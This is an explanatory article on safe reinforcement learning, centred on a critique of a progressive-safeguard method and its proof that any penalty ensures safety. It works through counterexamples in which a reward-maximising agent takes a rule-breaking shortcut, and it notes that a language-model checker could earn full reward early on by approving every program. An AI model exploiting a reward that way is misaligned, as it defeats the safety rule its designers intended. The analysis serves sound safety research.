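# Relaxing Safety Constraints in Stages When Training AI Agents

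## Why an agent might be forbidden something now and allowed it later

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Some errors are too harmful to learn from in this way, such as a walking robot breaking in a fall or a car hitting a pedestrian. Engineers therefore restrict what a program may do while it learns. A restriction that suits a beginner can hinder the program later, so one response is to start with strict limits and relax them in stages as its behaviour improves. Some researchers do the reverse, starting with loose limits and tightening them.

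*Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty using a grid modelled on the video game Minecraft. Some squares hold lava, and others hold wood or a workbench. At each step the learning program, or *agent*, chooses to move north, south, east or west, or to stay put. The move goes as chosen 95 percent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Once the agent has picked up wood and taken it to the workbench, it has in effect built a bridge and can cross lava safely.

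Suppose a reward lies on the far side of the lava. A rule against ever touching lava keeps the agent safe, apart from the occasional slip, but the agent will never collect that reward. Without a rule, the agent may eventually reach it, but only after learning about lava by falling in many times. Omi and colleagues left ordinary reinforcement learning off their chart of safety violations in this grid because it had orders of magnitude more violations than the other methods. A designer would like the rule to change once the agent knows about bridges.

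### How an agent learns

The *state* is the agent's situation at a given moment. Here, that means its square and anything else that matters, such as whether it carries wood. In each state the agent chooses an *action*, and the environment returns a *reward* and a new state. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its *policy*, written π. A policy may be random, assigning each action a probability.

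A good policy has to look beyond the next reward. The usual yardstick is the *expected discounted return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives after ten steps counts for about 3.5 now. The *action value* $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same sum for an agent that takes action $a$ first and then follows π. In a small grid, the agent can keep a table of action values, one for each pair of state and action, and correct them as rewards come in. Larger problems need a neural network instead.

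An agent with correct action values could always take the best action. A learning agent has only estimates, so it must explore, which means sometimes trying actions that look worse in case they turn out better than it estimated. A common method, epsilon-greedy, takes a random action some small fraction of the time. If that fraction is one in ten and there are five actions, an agent standing beside lava will step into it about once in fifty tries, however much it has learned about lava.

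### Exploration as a safety problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, lists safe exploration as one of its problems. A bad experiment in a video game loses the agent some points, but in the real world it may destroy the agent or trap it in a state it cannot leave. Random exploration does nothing to avoid these outcomes, and according to the paper, cleverer methods that pursue one exploratory plan over a long period could do even more harm. Yet a little prior knowledge is often enough to identify a safer way to learn. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

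In 2016, engineers usually hand-coded rules for avoiding danger. A robot helicopter, for example, might override its learned policy and climb whenever it came too close to the ground. This works when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. A person could instead approve each risky action, but the agent may take too many exploratory actions, or take them too fast, for anyone to judge. Another proposal in the agenda is *bounded exploration*, which lets the agent act freely inside a region where even the worst action is recoverable, such as the air well above the ground for a quadcopter. Relaxing constraints in stages can be seen as bounded exploration in which the region expands over time.

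*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a set of test environments, defined the problem as getting an agent to respect safety constraints during its initial learning period as well as in normal operation. The problem is still open. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls it a fundamental challenge that limits the use of reinforcement learning in the real world.

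### Keeping cost apart from reward

The obvious way to discourage an agent from touching lava is to subtract from its reward when it does, but the size of the penalty is a guess. If the penalty is too small, the agent still takes shortcuts that occasionally land it in the lava. If it is too large, the agent may stop moving altogether. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that such penalty weights need tuning and do not guarantee that the agent respects the constraint.

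Most work in the field therefore keeps a second account. A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, is a decision problem with a reward and a separate safety cost $c$, in which the agent must solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected discounted return from the starting states, $J_c(\pi)$ is the same sum with costs in place of rewards, and $d$ is the *cost limit*, also called the safety budget. In the grid, $c$ could be 1 whenever the agent enters lava and 0 otherwise. Leaving discounting aside, a limit of 0.1 then allows one fall in every ten episodes, an episode being one attempt from start to finish.

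That limit applies to an average, so a policy that falls ten times in one episode and not at all in the next ninety-nine satisfies it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes limits on expected cost from stricter ones, which limit probabilities or hold state by state. Constraints on every step are hard to learn, and designers often enforce them from outside with a *safety filter*, which blocks or replaces an unsafe action before the agent carries it out. Kushwaha and colleagues also describe constraints of the form "always avoid region X unless Y happens". The lava rule has this form. Whether a step onto lava is safe depends on what the agent did earlier, so something has to track the history. Omi and colleagues use a small state machine for this, which they call a safeguard.

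### Safe by the end, or safe all along

The CMDP formula constrains the policy that training finally produces. It places no condition on the policies the agent tries along the way, and a common method of solving it shows why that matters. The method gives the safety cost a price λ, trains the agent on the reward minus λ times the cost, and keeps adjusting the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

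with α a small step size. The price goes up when the agent's cost exceeds the limit and comes down when there is room to spare. An agent that starts with too low a price has to overspend before the price rises, so violations during training are part of how the method finds its answer. Other algorithms are more careful. Constrained policy optimization, a widely used one, applies the limit at every update, but the guarantee behind it, as Shperberg, Liu and Stone set out in *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), caps how far the expected cost may overshoot the limit and does not rule out an overshoot.

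Vignola and colleagues make the stronger demand explicit. Writing $\pi_n$ for the policy the agent uses in episode $n$, they require

$$J_c(\pi_n) \le d \quad \text{for every } n$$

including the very first episode. Without some prior knowledge this is hopeless, because nobody can certify any policy as safe in surroundings about which nothing is known. Their method assumes a rough model of the environment with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy that is safe under every model within that bound. When an agent has no model, expectations have to come down. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, hold that such an agent will almost certainly visit unsafe regions while it learns, and they aim to reduce the number of *training violations*, meaning breaches of a constraint before learning is over.

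Counting breaches is the simplest measure. Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, instead add up how far the expected cost exceeds the limit in each training episode, counting episodes under the limit as zero. An agent therefore cannot make up for a disastrous episode by being extra careful in the next.

Agents that fail far less often during training can still be slightly less safe afterwards. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft. Agents without protection failed an average of about 1,229 times each during training, while agents trained under a sequence of automatic rescues failed 1.6 times. In later tests without rescues, the unprotected agents failed in 7.9 percent of landings and the protected agents in 10.5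 percent. An evaluation based only on these tests would slightly favor the unprotected agents because it would leave out their failures during training.

Shperberg and colleagues argue that strict limits during training are unnecessary and can lead to worse policies when an accurate simulator or a safe training ground exists. The case for these limits is strongest when the agent must learn on real machinery. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives the standard examples: collisions in autonomous driving and robots that injure workers or damage equipment.

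### Curricula, and the comparison with children

*Curriculum learning* means training on easier material first and harder material later. In reinforcement learning, the usual aim is faster learning: an agent that would never reach a distant goal by chance may reach a nearby one and build on that. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) divides the work into generating intermediate tasks, ordering them, and transferring what the agent learned from each task to the next. Without transfer, the agent would start each task from scratch.

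Turchetta and colleagues believed their 2020 method was the first to use a curriculum to keep an agent safe. Each *stage* of such a curriculum is a period of training under one fixed *protection*, which may be a written rule, a rescue, a cost limit or a filter on actions. A teacher or schedule determines when the next stage begins.

The researchers explain the idea with examples from childhood. Turchetta and colleagues describe a child learning to ride a bicycle, first with training wheels, then with a parent running behind, then alone but with elbow and knee guards. Each step depends on how well the child is seen to ride. They also note that people eventually remove the training wheels because the wheels start to hold the child back. Omi and colleagues describe parents exposing their children to controlled amounts of risk. They cite *scaffolding*, the support a teacher gives and later withdraws,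 and the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's *zone of proximal development*, the range of things a learner can do with help but not yet alone. They therefore recommend setting tasks at the edge of what the agent can currently manage.

The bicycle analogy is not evidence, and it is especially suspect because an equally natural story supports the opposite method, tightening the constraint in stages. Shperberg and colleagues ask the reader to imagine rescue workers who will have three minutes in freezing water before hypothermia sets in. The workers first practise in warmer water with a fifteen-minute limit, which is then shortened until they can do the job in three. Both stories are plausible accounts of how people learn. The bicycle analogy also omits a relevant difference, since a child already has a fear of falling and some grasp of the word "careful", whereas an agent that starts from nothing has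 only the caution that training gives it.

### What a curriculum can change

Researchers have built such curricula by changing four different things, and "relaxing" and "tightening" mean something slightly different for each.

| What changes | Relaxing | Tightening |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | The new rule permits sequences of events that the old one forbade | The new rule forbids sequences that the old one permitted |
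| Rescue | The agent may come closer to danger before the rescue | The rescue comes sooner |
| Cost limit | The limit rises | The limit falls |
| Task | Hazards lie nearer the agent's route | Hazards lie further from its route |

Omi and colleagues replace the written rule "Never touch lava" with one that permits touching lava after wood and the workbench. The new rule still allows everything the old one did.

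Turchetta and colleagues change the rescue, which they call an *intervention*. It consists of a set of trigger states and a way of choosing the safe state to which the agent returns. Shrinking the set of trigger states is relaxing in the plain sense, but the word fits less well when a designer changes where the agent returns. Sending the agent all the way to the start instead of back one step makes a mistake set it back further, without changing how near it may go to danger.

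Koprulu and colleagues keep the safety threshold fixed and change the agent's tasks in stages, starting with tasks in which it can keep its safety cost low. In their example, a driving agent's first traffic scene has no cars or pedestrians. Later stages expose the agent to more hazards.

The two directions conflict most directly over the cost limit. Sootla and colleagues start with a limit below the final one and raise it, while Shperberg and colleagues start with a limit above the final one and lower it. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) also lowers the limit, and addresses tight resource budgets as well as safety requirements. Both kinds of schedule end at the same limit, but a falling schedule allows the agent to exceed that limit until the last stage. An agent that obeys every stage of a rising schedule stays within the final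 limit throughout, because any policy that keeps within a limit of 2 also keeps within a limit of 5.

The drawback of the rising schedule is that it keeps the agent from experiencing parts of the task. Shperberg and colleagues built a small grid in which a river separates the agent from its goal. The shortest crossing takes five steps in the water, and the limit is five. Two standard algorithms trained under that limit from the start both learned never to leave the first square. Starting with a lower limit would not have helped, because no permitted route reaches the goal when the limit is four. Sootla and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the task is solvable at every limit on the schedule.

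## Safety rules written as a sequence of state machines

In Progressive Safeguarded Learning (PSL), a method from Omi and colleagues, a safeguard runs alongside the agent and tracks its history. Once the agent has broken the safety rule, the safeguard replaces the task reward with a penalty. To relax the rule, the designer swaps in a different safeguard.

### How a safeguard works

The machine takes *labels* as input, rather than grid squares or video game pixels. Labels are short names for the things that matter to safety. In the Minecraft grid these are lava, creeper (a monster), wood, iron, workbench and smith table. An agent can misread its surroundings, so PSL uses a function $\Lambda(s,l)$, the probability that the agent attaches the set of labels $l$ to state $s$. In an example from Omi and colleagues, a self-driving car processes its sensor signals and labels a state "pedestrian"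 with some probability.

The *safeguard* is a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of internal states and moves between them as labels arrive. It begins each episode in a starting state $q_0$, and a transition function δ determines its next state from its current state and the incoming labels. Some of its states are *accepting*, and an episode that ends in one of them has obeyed the rule. Others form the *rejecting sink*, from which the machine can never return to an accepting state. Under the rule "never touch lava", an agent that falls into lava sends the machine into the sink, where it stays for the rest of the episode even if the agent climbs out.

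The formal definition of the sink is slightly too loose. It describes a maximal set of states that can all reach one another and include no accepting state, but it omits the requirement that no transition leaves the set. The rest of the argument depends on that requirement.

With the safeguard in place, the agent learns about pairs $(s,q)$ of an environment state and a machine state. One step of training goes as follows:

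1. The agent takes an action, and the environment returns a new state $s'$.
2. The labelling function produces labels $l'$ for $s'$.
3. The safeguard moves from $q$ to $q' = \delta(q, l')$.
4. The agent receives the penalty if $q'$ lies in the sink, and the ordinary task reward if it does not.
5. The agent updates its estimates for the pair $(s,q)$ and chooses its next action from the pair $(s',q')$.

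Omi and colleagues call the enlarged decision problem "fictitious" because the program never builds it. A grid of 100 squares and a safeguard with four states make 400 pairs, but the program only computes the machine's next state as the agent moves. In the neural-network version, PSL keeps separate network parameters and stores of past experience for each machine state.

Whether lava is safe depends on what the agent has already done. The agent's current square doesn't record that history, but pairing the square with the machine state adds the information needed to apply the rule. Standard learning algorithms require the current state to include this information, so they work on the pairs without modification. The learned policy also takes both the square and the machine state as input, so the machine has to keep running after training to serve as memory.

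The reward rule is

$$R = \begin{cases} r_N & \text{if } q' \text{ is in the rejecting sink} \\ r_M & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $r_N$ is the penalty and $r_M$ is whatever the environment pays for that step. After a breach the penalty recurs at every remaining step of the episode, and the agent can no longer earn anything by finishing the task.

A safeguard in PSL penalizes unsafe actions but never blocks them. The agent can walk into the lava, whereas a safety filter would stop it at the edge. An untrained agent will therefore break even the simplest rule, and has to learn from the penalties to follow it.

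A labelling mistake can affect the rest of an episode because the sink is permanent. If a detector wrongly reports lava on one step in a hundred, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 100-step episode is about 63 percent, and a single false alarm turns all the remaining rewards into penalties. If the detector misses real lava, the agent touches it without a penalty.

### Roots in logically constrained learning

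PSL belongs to a line of work that pairs an environment with a state machine built from a logical formula. Some earlier methods of this kind needed to know or estimate the environment's transition probabilities. In *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2018) showed how an agent could learn in such a pairing without doing either. They started from a formula in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Software translated the formula into a state machine. The agent earned a positive reward for reaching accepting states that it still had to visit, and zero otherwise.

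In one experiment, a version of Pac-Man, the formula required the agent to eat two pieces of food in either order and never touch a ghost. The agent settled on a winning policy after almost 20,000 episodes. An ordinary learning algorithm rewarded for winning the game succeeded only occasionally, by chance.

In the 2018 method, the agent earned reward only by satisfying the formula. Hasanbeig and colleagues argued that an agent with the highest expected reward must therefore also have the highest probability of satisfying the formula. PSL keeps the task reward, so the agent has to balance the task against the penalty. PSL also uses a series of rules instead of one, and its designer draws the state machines by hand.

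### Five safeguards for the Minecraft grid

Omi and colleagues wrote five safeguards for their grid. The first two are "basic", and the others build on them. "Bridge" and "sword" in the table are the paper's examples of what the agent might make from the materials.

| Safeguard | Rule |
|---|---|
| Lava | Touching lava is always a breach |
| Creeper | Touching a creeper is always a breach |
| Wood | Lava and creepers are both still breaches after the agent has taken wood |
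| Bridge | Lava is safe once the agent has taken wood and then gone to the workbench |
| Sword | A creeper is safe once the agent has taken wood and iron and gone to the smith table |

The wood safeguard forbids exactly what the lava and creeper safeguards together forbid, so it relaxes nothing, but it adds a machine state for "has wood". The agent can then learn how to behave while carrying wood under a rule that is still strict, before the bridge safeguard makes wood the first step towards a new permission. This is probably why the wood safeguard is included, though Omi and colleagues describe it only as a slightly more complicated specification.

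Consider an agent that takes wood, goes to the workbench and steps onto lava. The wood and bridge safeguards respond to these events differently:

| Event | State of the wood safeguard | State of the bridge safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Episode begins | start | start |
| Agent takes wood | has wood | has wood |
| Agent reaches the workbench | has wood | has bridge |
| Agent steps onto lava | breach | has bridge |

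Under the wood safeguard, the agent receives the penalty when it steps onto the lava and at every later step, whereas under the bridge safeguard it keeps collecting the task reward. The order of events also matters. An agent that takes wood, steps onto lava and then visits the workbench breaks both rules, because the bridge safeguard is still in its "has wood" state when it receives the lava label.

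Permission therefore changes on two timescales. Within an episode, the bridge safeguard forbids lava until the agent reaches the workbench. The machine returns to its starting state when the episode ends, so the agent must reach the workbench again in the next episode before lava is allowed. Between stages of training, the designer replaces the wood safeguard with the bridge safeguard, and this change persists across episodes.

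Only the change between stages depends on the agent's skill. Within an episode, an unskilled agent that happens to pass the wood and the workbench gets the same permission as an expert. The designer is responsible for withholding the bridge safeguard until the agent has learned to follow the stricter rule.

### The claim that any penalty will do

Omi and colleagues justify the reward rule with Theorem 15. They assume that some policy lets the agent reach a desired state without breaking the safety rule. They then prove that for any penalty below the task reward, $r_N < r_M$, a policy that maximizes expected discounted return also maximizes the probability of never breaking the safety rule.

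This would remove the guesswork usually involved in setting penalties. If task rewards lie between 0 and 1, for example, a penalty of −0.01 would work as well as one of −1,000. The paper describes its reward design as "leaving no room for the unintended consequences of reward misspecification".

The proof divides the paths that the agent might take under a policy π into those that obey the rule and those that break it. If $P_\pi$ is the probability of obeying, then

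$$V^{\pi} = P_\pi \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{return} \mid \text{obeys}] + (1-P_\pi) \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{return} \mid \text{breaks}]$$

So far this is correct. The next step puts a constant in place of each expected return:

$$V^{\pi} = P_\pi \cdot \frac{r_M}{1-\gamma} + (1-P_\pi) \cdot \frac{r_N}{1-\gamma}$$

The fractions appear because a reward of $r$ at every step forever has a discounted sum of $r/(1-\gamma)$. The expression rises with $P_\pi$ whenever $r_M$ is larger than $r_N$, so the policy with the highest return would also be the safest.

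However, the environment's reward, $r_M$, is not constant. If it were the same at every step, there would be no task to learn. The conclusion follows only under the substitution's two assumptions, that all safe paths are equally rewarding and that the breach on every unsafe path happens at the first step.

### A shortcut that beats the safe route

It is easy to construct a case in which the theorem fails. Let the discount factor be 0.9 and the penalty −1 at every step after a breach, and give the agent two routes:

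- The detour is completely safe. It earns 0 for ten steps and then 1 per step forever.
- The shortcut earns 1 per step from the start with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 the agent breaks the rule on the first step and receives −1 per step forever.

A reward of 1 per step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the expected returns are

$$V_{\text{detour}} = 0.9^{10} \times 10 \approx 3.49$$

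$$V_{\text{shortcut}} = 0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-10) = 8$$

The theorem's conditions hold because a safe policy exists and −1 is below both task rewards. But an agent that maximizes its return will still take the shortcut and break the rule in one episode out of ten. With $r_M$ fixed at 1, the constants in the proof would have given the detour 10 and the shortcut 8, which is the wrong ranking.

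The detour is better only when $9 + r_N < 3.49$, so the penalty has to be below about −5.5. If the shortcut led to a breach only one time in a hundred, the penalty would have to be below about −64. The designer would need to know how likely a breach is to choose the penalty, and PSL assumes that the agent does not know these probabilities in advance.

Discounting causes much of this problem. With a discount factor of 0.99, the detour is worth 90.4 and the shortcut 80, and a penalty of −1 is enough. PSL's training objective sums the rewards over an episode of fixed length, without discounting. Over $H$ steps the detour earns $H - 10$ and the shortcut averages $0.8H$, so the shortcut still has the higher return in any episode of fewer than 50 steps.

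A constant task reward would not rescue the theorem either, because the timing of a breach also matters. Suppose that every safe step earns 0. One policy breaks the rule on the first step with probability 0.1 and is otherwise safe forever. Another is certain to break it, but only after 30 steps. With a penalty of −1, the policy with the small risk has a return of −1 and the policy with the certain breach has a return of about −0.42. The agent will choose the certain breach. Raising the penalty does not help, because it multiplies both returns by the same factor. (Neither policy is completely safe, but the proof requires only a policy that is safe with some probability.)

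The 2018 theorem has a similar weakness. Suppose the formula requires the agent to reach a goal region and stay there. A slow route is certain to get there after ten steps, and a fast route gets there at once with probability 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.9, the fast route has a higher expected return even though it is less likely to satisfy the formula.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that the difficulty is general. They studied *reward machines*, which are state machines that set the reward according to what has happened so far. A safeguard together with its reward rule is a reward machine. They constructed a four-state environment in which every reward machine, with any discount factor, fails for some transition probabilities. Under those probabilities, the policy with the highest return is not the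 one most likely to meet the requirement. Their written proof covers the requirement of reaching a goal, and they note that it is easy to modify for safety.

Alur and colleagues also found that scoring a policy by its average reward per step over an unlimited run solves the problem for rules of this kind. A late breach then counts as much as an early one. In the example with the 30-step delay, the small risk averages −0.1 and the certain breach −1, so the small risk correctly ranks higher. However, their result covers only rewards that depend solely on the rule, and a separate task reward could still outweigh the reward from the rule.

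In the Minecraft grid, one move in twenty goes in a random direction, so on an open map a series of slips can carry the agent from any square into the lava. An agent that kept moving forever under the lava safeguard would eventually fall in, whatever its policy, so every policy would have zero probability of never breaking the rule. Comparing policies by safety is therefore useful here only for episodes of limited length, but the return in Theorem 15 covers unlimited ones.

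This does not show that agents trained with PSL take dangerous shortcuts, and Omi and colleagues report few violations in their experiments. But the theorem does not guarantee that result, so the case for the method has to rest on the experiments.

### How large the penalty has to be

Theorem 15 does hold in a narrower setting, where each action has only one possible outcome and the agent can avoid a breach up to the last step. Just before a breach, the agent can either breach and receive the penalty forever, or stay safe and receive at least the lowest task reward forever. Breaching is therefore worse whenever the penalty is below that lowest reward.

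In many real problems the last chance to avoid a breach comes earlier. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is going too fast to stop. They call such a state *irrecoverable* and assume that a violation follows within some number of steps $H$. Their reward design is nearly the same as PSL's, with a reward of $-C$ at every step once the agent is in an unsafe state. An agent in an irrecoverable state can still collect up to $r_{\max}$ per step until the violation, while a safe agent is sure of at least $r_{\min}$ per step forever. For the safe choice always to be better, it is enough that

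$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, $C$ must exceed about 1.9 when $H$ is 10, and about 22.6 when $H$ is 30.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, also studied deterministic systems and reached a similar conclusion. If the time to failure has an upper bound, some finite penalty is large enough, and so is any larger one. The threshold can be extremely high for a short-sighted agent, because it grows exponentially with the ratio of the time to failure to how far ahead the agent's discounting lets it look.

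Penalties work poorly when the designer is willing to accept a small risk. In an example by Massiani and colleagues, the best policy within the risk limit takes the risky action one time in ten. That policy maximizes reward minus penalty only when the penalty is exactly 10, but then so does every other policy, including one that always takes the risky action. A designer who wants a risk limit above zero is better off with a constrained Markov decision process, which limits risk separately from the reward.

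A safe value for the penalty is much harder to find when outcomes are random. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to this case in an appendix. They count an action as irrecoverable if it leads to a violation with probability at least $p$ even when the agent does its best afterwards, and they assume that a violation then follows within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. Their formula for the penalty is valid only if $q\gamma^H$ is greater than $p$. But they also note that $q$ cannot be greater than $p$. If that is right, the condition can never hold. They present the extension as a possibility and did not test it.

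Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, made more headway with chance by leaving out discounting. Their tasks end either at a goal or in an unsafe state, and they derive this threshold for the reward in unsafe states:

$$\bar{R} = \min\left\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{K}\right\}$$

$D$ is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish. $K$ measures how much control the agent has. For each pair of policies, there is a state where their probabilities of ending safely differ most, and $K$ is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. If rewards lie between −1 and 0 and $D$ is 20, the threshold is −20 when the agent has full control ($K = 1$) and −200 when $K$ is 0.1. The less the agent's choices affect its safety, the larger the penalty has to be to make the safer choice worthwhile.

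A designer will rarely know $D$ or $K$, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the agent estimate the penalty as it learns, by subtracting the highest value it has estimated for any state from the lowest. Setting an enormous penalty would avoid this step, but it can slow learning. In their lava grid, where random actions replaced a quarter of the agent's choices, large penalties made training take longer. Thomas and colleagues likewise found that a larger penalty led to fewer violations but slower progress on the task.

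In a video-game experiment with PSL, Omi and colleagues also noticed that a larger penalty significantly reduced violations during training, although the final policies earned the same expected reward. Theorem 15 concerns only the final policy, so even with a correct version, the designer would still need to consider violations during training when choosing a penalty. Another option is to measure safety and reward separately. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) combines state machines with a safety function that the agent learns separately from the value of its rewards.

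### What the designer has to supply

PSL does not need a model of the environment, so it can be used in settings that rule out many other safe-learning methods. But it takes a good deal of human work, because people must define the labels and the state machines, put the machines in order, decide when to switch from one to the next, and set the size of the penalty.

Labels are easy to get in a grid, where the program already stores what is on each square. For a car, labeling pedestrians reliably is a large engineering project. Omi and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires some prior knowledge of the unsafe elements in the environment and of whether the agent can detect them.

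They point to Jackson system development, a software design method from the 1980s, as a way to design the state machines. The designer first lists the things that matter to safety, such as lava and creepers, and writes a simple safeguard for each. The designer then adds further items, such as wood and the workbench, to the existing safeguards to make the rules more detailed. This process sets the order of the stages, with simple prohibitions first and conditional permissions later.

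Each conditional permission relies on the designer's assumption about what makes a hazard safe. The bridge safeguard records that the agent took wood and reached the workbench, but it cannot check that a bridge exists. If the designer's assumption is wrong, the agent will learn to walk into the hazard without any penalty.

The least developed part of the method is deciding when to switch safeguards. Omi and colleagues switch once the expected return from the starting state has converged, reasoning that the agent can by then keep to the current safeguard. Their published algorithm takes a single safeguard as input and has no test for when to introduce the next. A stable return is also weak evidence of safety. In the shortcut example, the return settles at 8 while the agent still breaks the rule in a tenth of its episodes. Counting recent breaches would be a more direct test.

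Language models may eventually take over some of the rule-writing. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), a language-model agent writes its own safety rules. After each round of episodes, it reviews its rewards and any danger warnings, looks for the actions that came before the warnings, and rewrites the rules for the next round. Designers no longer have to draw state machines by hand, but someone still has to provide the warnings, and the agent has to trigger them before it can learn from them. With PSL, a designer who already knows that lava is dangerous can add a rule against it before the agent takes its first step.

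## Tests of rule sequences in a gridworld, a video game and a language model

Omi and colleagues tested PSL on the Minecraft grid, a map in the video game Doom, and GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In both games, PSL earned about as much reward as ordinary reinforcement learning and broke the safety rules much less often. The language-model test is hard to compare with the other two because its rules became stricter from stage to stage and the model could not cause harm during training.

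### The Minecraft grid

The agent started with the basic rules against lava and creepers, then moved on to the wood, bridge and sword safeguards. Omi and colleagues ran the experiment ten times and compared PSL with three alternatives:

- *Plain reinforcement learning* uses no safeguard.
- *Intrinsic fear*, a method from 2016, also penalizes states that come shortly before an unsafe one.
- *Training on the final rule alone* gives the agent the sword safeguard from the first episode, with no earlier stages.

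PSL's expected return was close to that of plain reinforcement learning. The agent trained only on the final rule had a lower return because it never explored the most rewarding parts of the map. Intrinsic fear's return was about as low. The final-rule agent also had more violations than PSL, while intrinsic fear and plain reinforcement learning had orders of magnitude more. Omi and colleagues plot these results as curves without giving totals, so the size of PSL's lead over the final-rule agent is hard to judge. For other grid layouts, they report only that PSL reached its objectives more efficiently.

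The final-rule agent's low return is puzzling. The sword safeguard appears to permit everything that the wood and bridge safeguards permit, so this agent was at least as free as the PSL agent for most of training. The rule did not keep it from the rewards, so the problem must have been in learning. Perhaps it rarely completed the whole sequence of wood, workbench and lava by chance, while every early contact with lava brought penalties for the rest of the episode.

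### The video game

ViZDoom is a research version of Doom in which the agent sees only the screen, from the player's viewpoint. Lava is unsafe until the agent has picked up a shield, and opening the door to an enemy is unsafe until the agent has both the shield and a weapon. As in the grid, the early rules forbid both hazards outright, and the later rules permit each one once the agent has the right equipment.

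Omi and colleagues added PSL to asynchronous proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that gathers experience from many copies of the game in parallel. Their plain baseline used the same algorithm with the game's own reward. Over ten runs, PSL matched the baseline's expected reward and had the fewest violations of the four methods. Results were similar on a second map.

Agents in this game give up unusually little reward by acting safely, because they earn points for picking up items as well as for damaging the enemy. Even an agent without a safeguard has a reason to collect the shield and the weapon. The experiment provides little evidence about tasks in which the safe route earns less reward, as in the shortcut example above.

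The earlier finding that larger penalties reduce violations during training comes from this game, again over ten runs. It makes the comparison with intrinsic fear harder to interpret, because intrinsic fear also has a penalty and Omi and colleagues do not report how they tuned it. A larger one might have narrowed the gap.

### Where PSL's advantage could come from

Unlike a plain agent, an agent trained with PSL has a penalty for breaches, a state machine that records what it has picked up, a sequence of rules, and a way to carry learned values from one rule to the next. Any of these could reduce violations. The memory alone might matter a good deal, because an agent cannot learn to cross lava only after picking up the shield if it cannot tell whether it has the shield. Omi and colleagues do not say whether the plain and intrinsic-fear agents had this information.

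The comparison with the final rule alone is more informative, since both agents had a safeguard and a penalty. But Omi and colleagues removed the earlier stages and the transfer of learned values together. They could have separated their effects by training one agent through the same stages without transfer, and another with transfer but with the stages in a random order. They report neither test, so it remains unclear whether the order of the rules matters.

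Training time is another possible explanation. PSL trains the agent on each of the grid's five safeguards in turn, until its return settles. If the final-rule agent trained only for as long as PSL's last stage, it had far less experience, and more training might have led it to the rewarding parts of the grid. Omi and colleagues do not report matching total training time. For violations, however, a mismatch would count in PSL's favor, because longer training gives an agent more opportunities to commit them.

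It is also unclear whether the researchers counted PSL's violations against the current rule or the final one. An agent in the wood stage that crosses lava after taking wood to the workbench has broken the current rule but not the final one, so counting against the current rule makes PSL look worse. In the lava-only stage, it can make PSL look better, because touching a creeper breaks only the final rule. However, Omi and colleagues describe the two basic rules as together discouraging contact with anything unsafe, which may mean the agent trained under both at once. If so, counting against the current rule could only have raised PSL's total.

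The reported drop in violations is plausible despite these gaps, because a difference of orders of magnitude from plain reinforcement learning is unlikely to come from how violations were counted. The drop is good evidence that the combination of penalty, memory and stages reduces violations, but weak evidence that the stages themselves do.

### A language model whose rule gets stricter

The GPT-2 experiment used short Python programs that open a network connection. The model had to answer 1 if a program was safe to deploy and 0 if not. An automated judge, following written instructions, gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and −10 for a wrong one. Omi and colleagues changed the judge's instructions twice during training.

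At first, a program could use any address and any port, which is a numbered channel for network traffic. The next instructions required port 8080. The last ones also ruled out two address settings, an empty one and 0.0.0.0, both of which make a program accept connections on all of the computer's network addresses. The correct answers for three of the example programs changed as follows:

| Program | Instructions 1 | Instructions 2 | Instructions 3 |
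|---|---|---|---|
| Port 3137, empty address | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Port 8080, empty address | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Port 8080, address 1.0.25.3 | Safe | Safe | Safe |

The set of safe programs shrinks at each stage, so the rules tighten, whereas the rules in both games relax. Under the first instructions, a model can earn the full reward by answering 1 every time. Anyone who used the model at that point would have had a security checker that approved every program.

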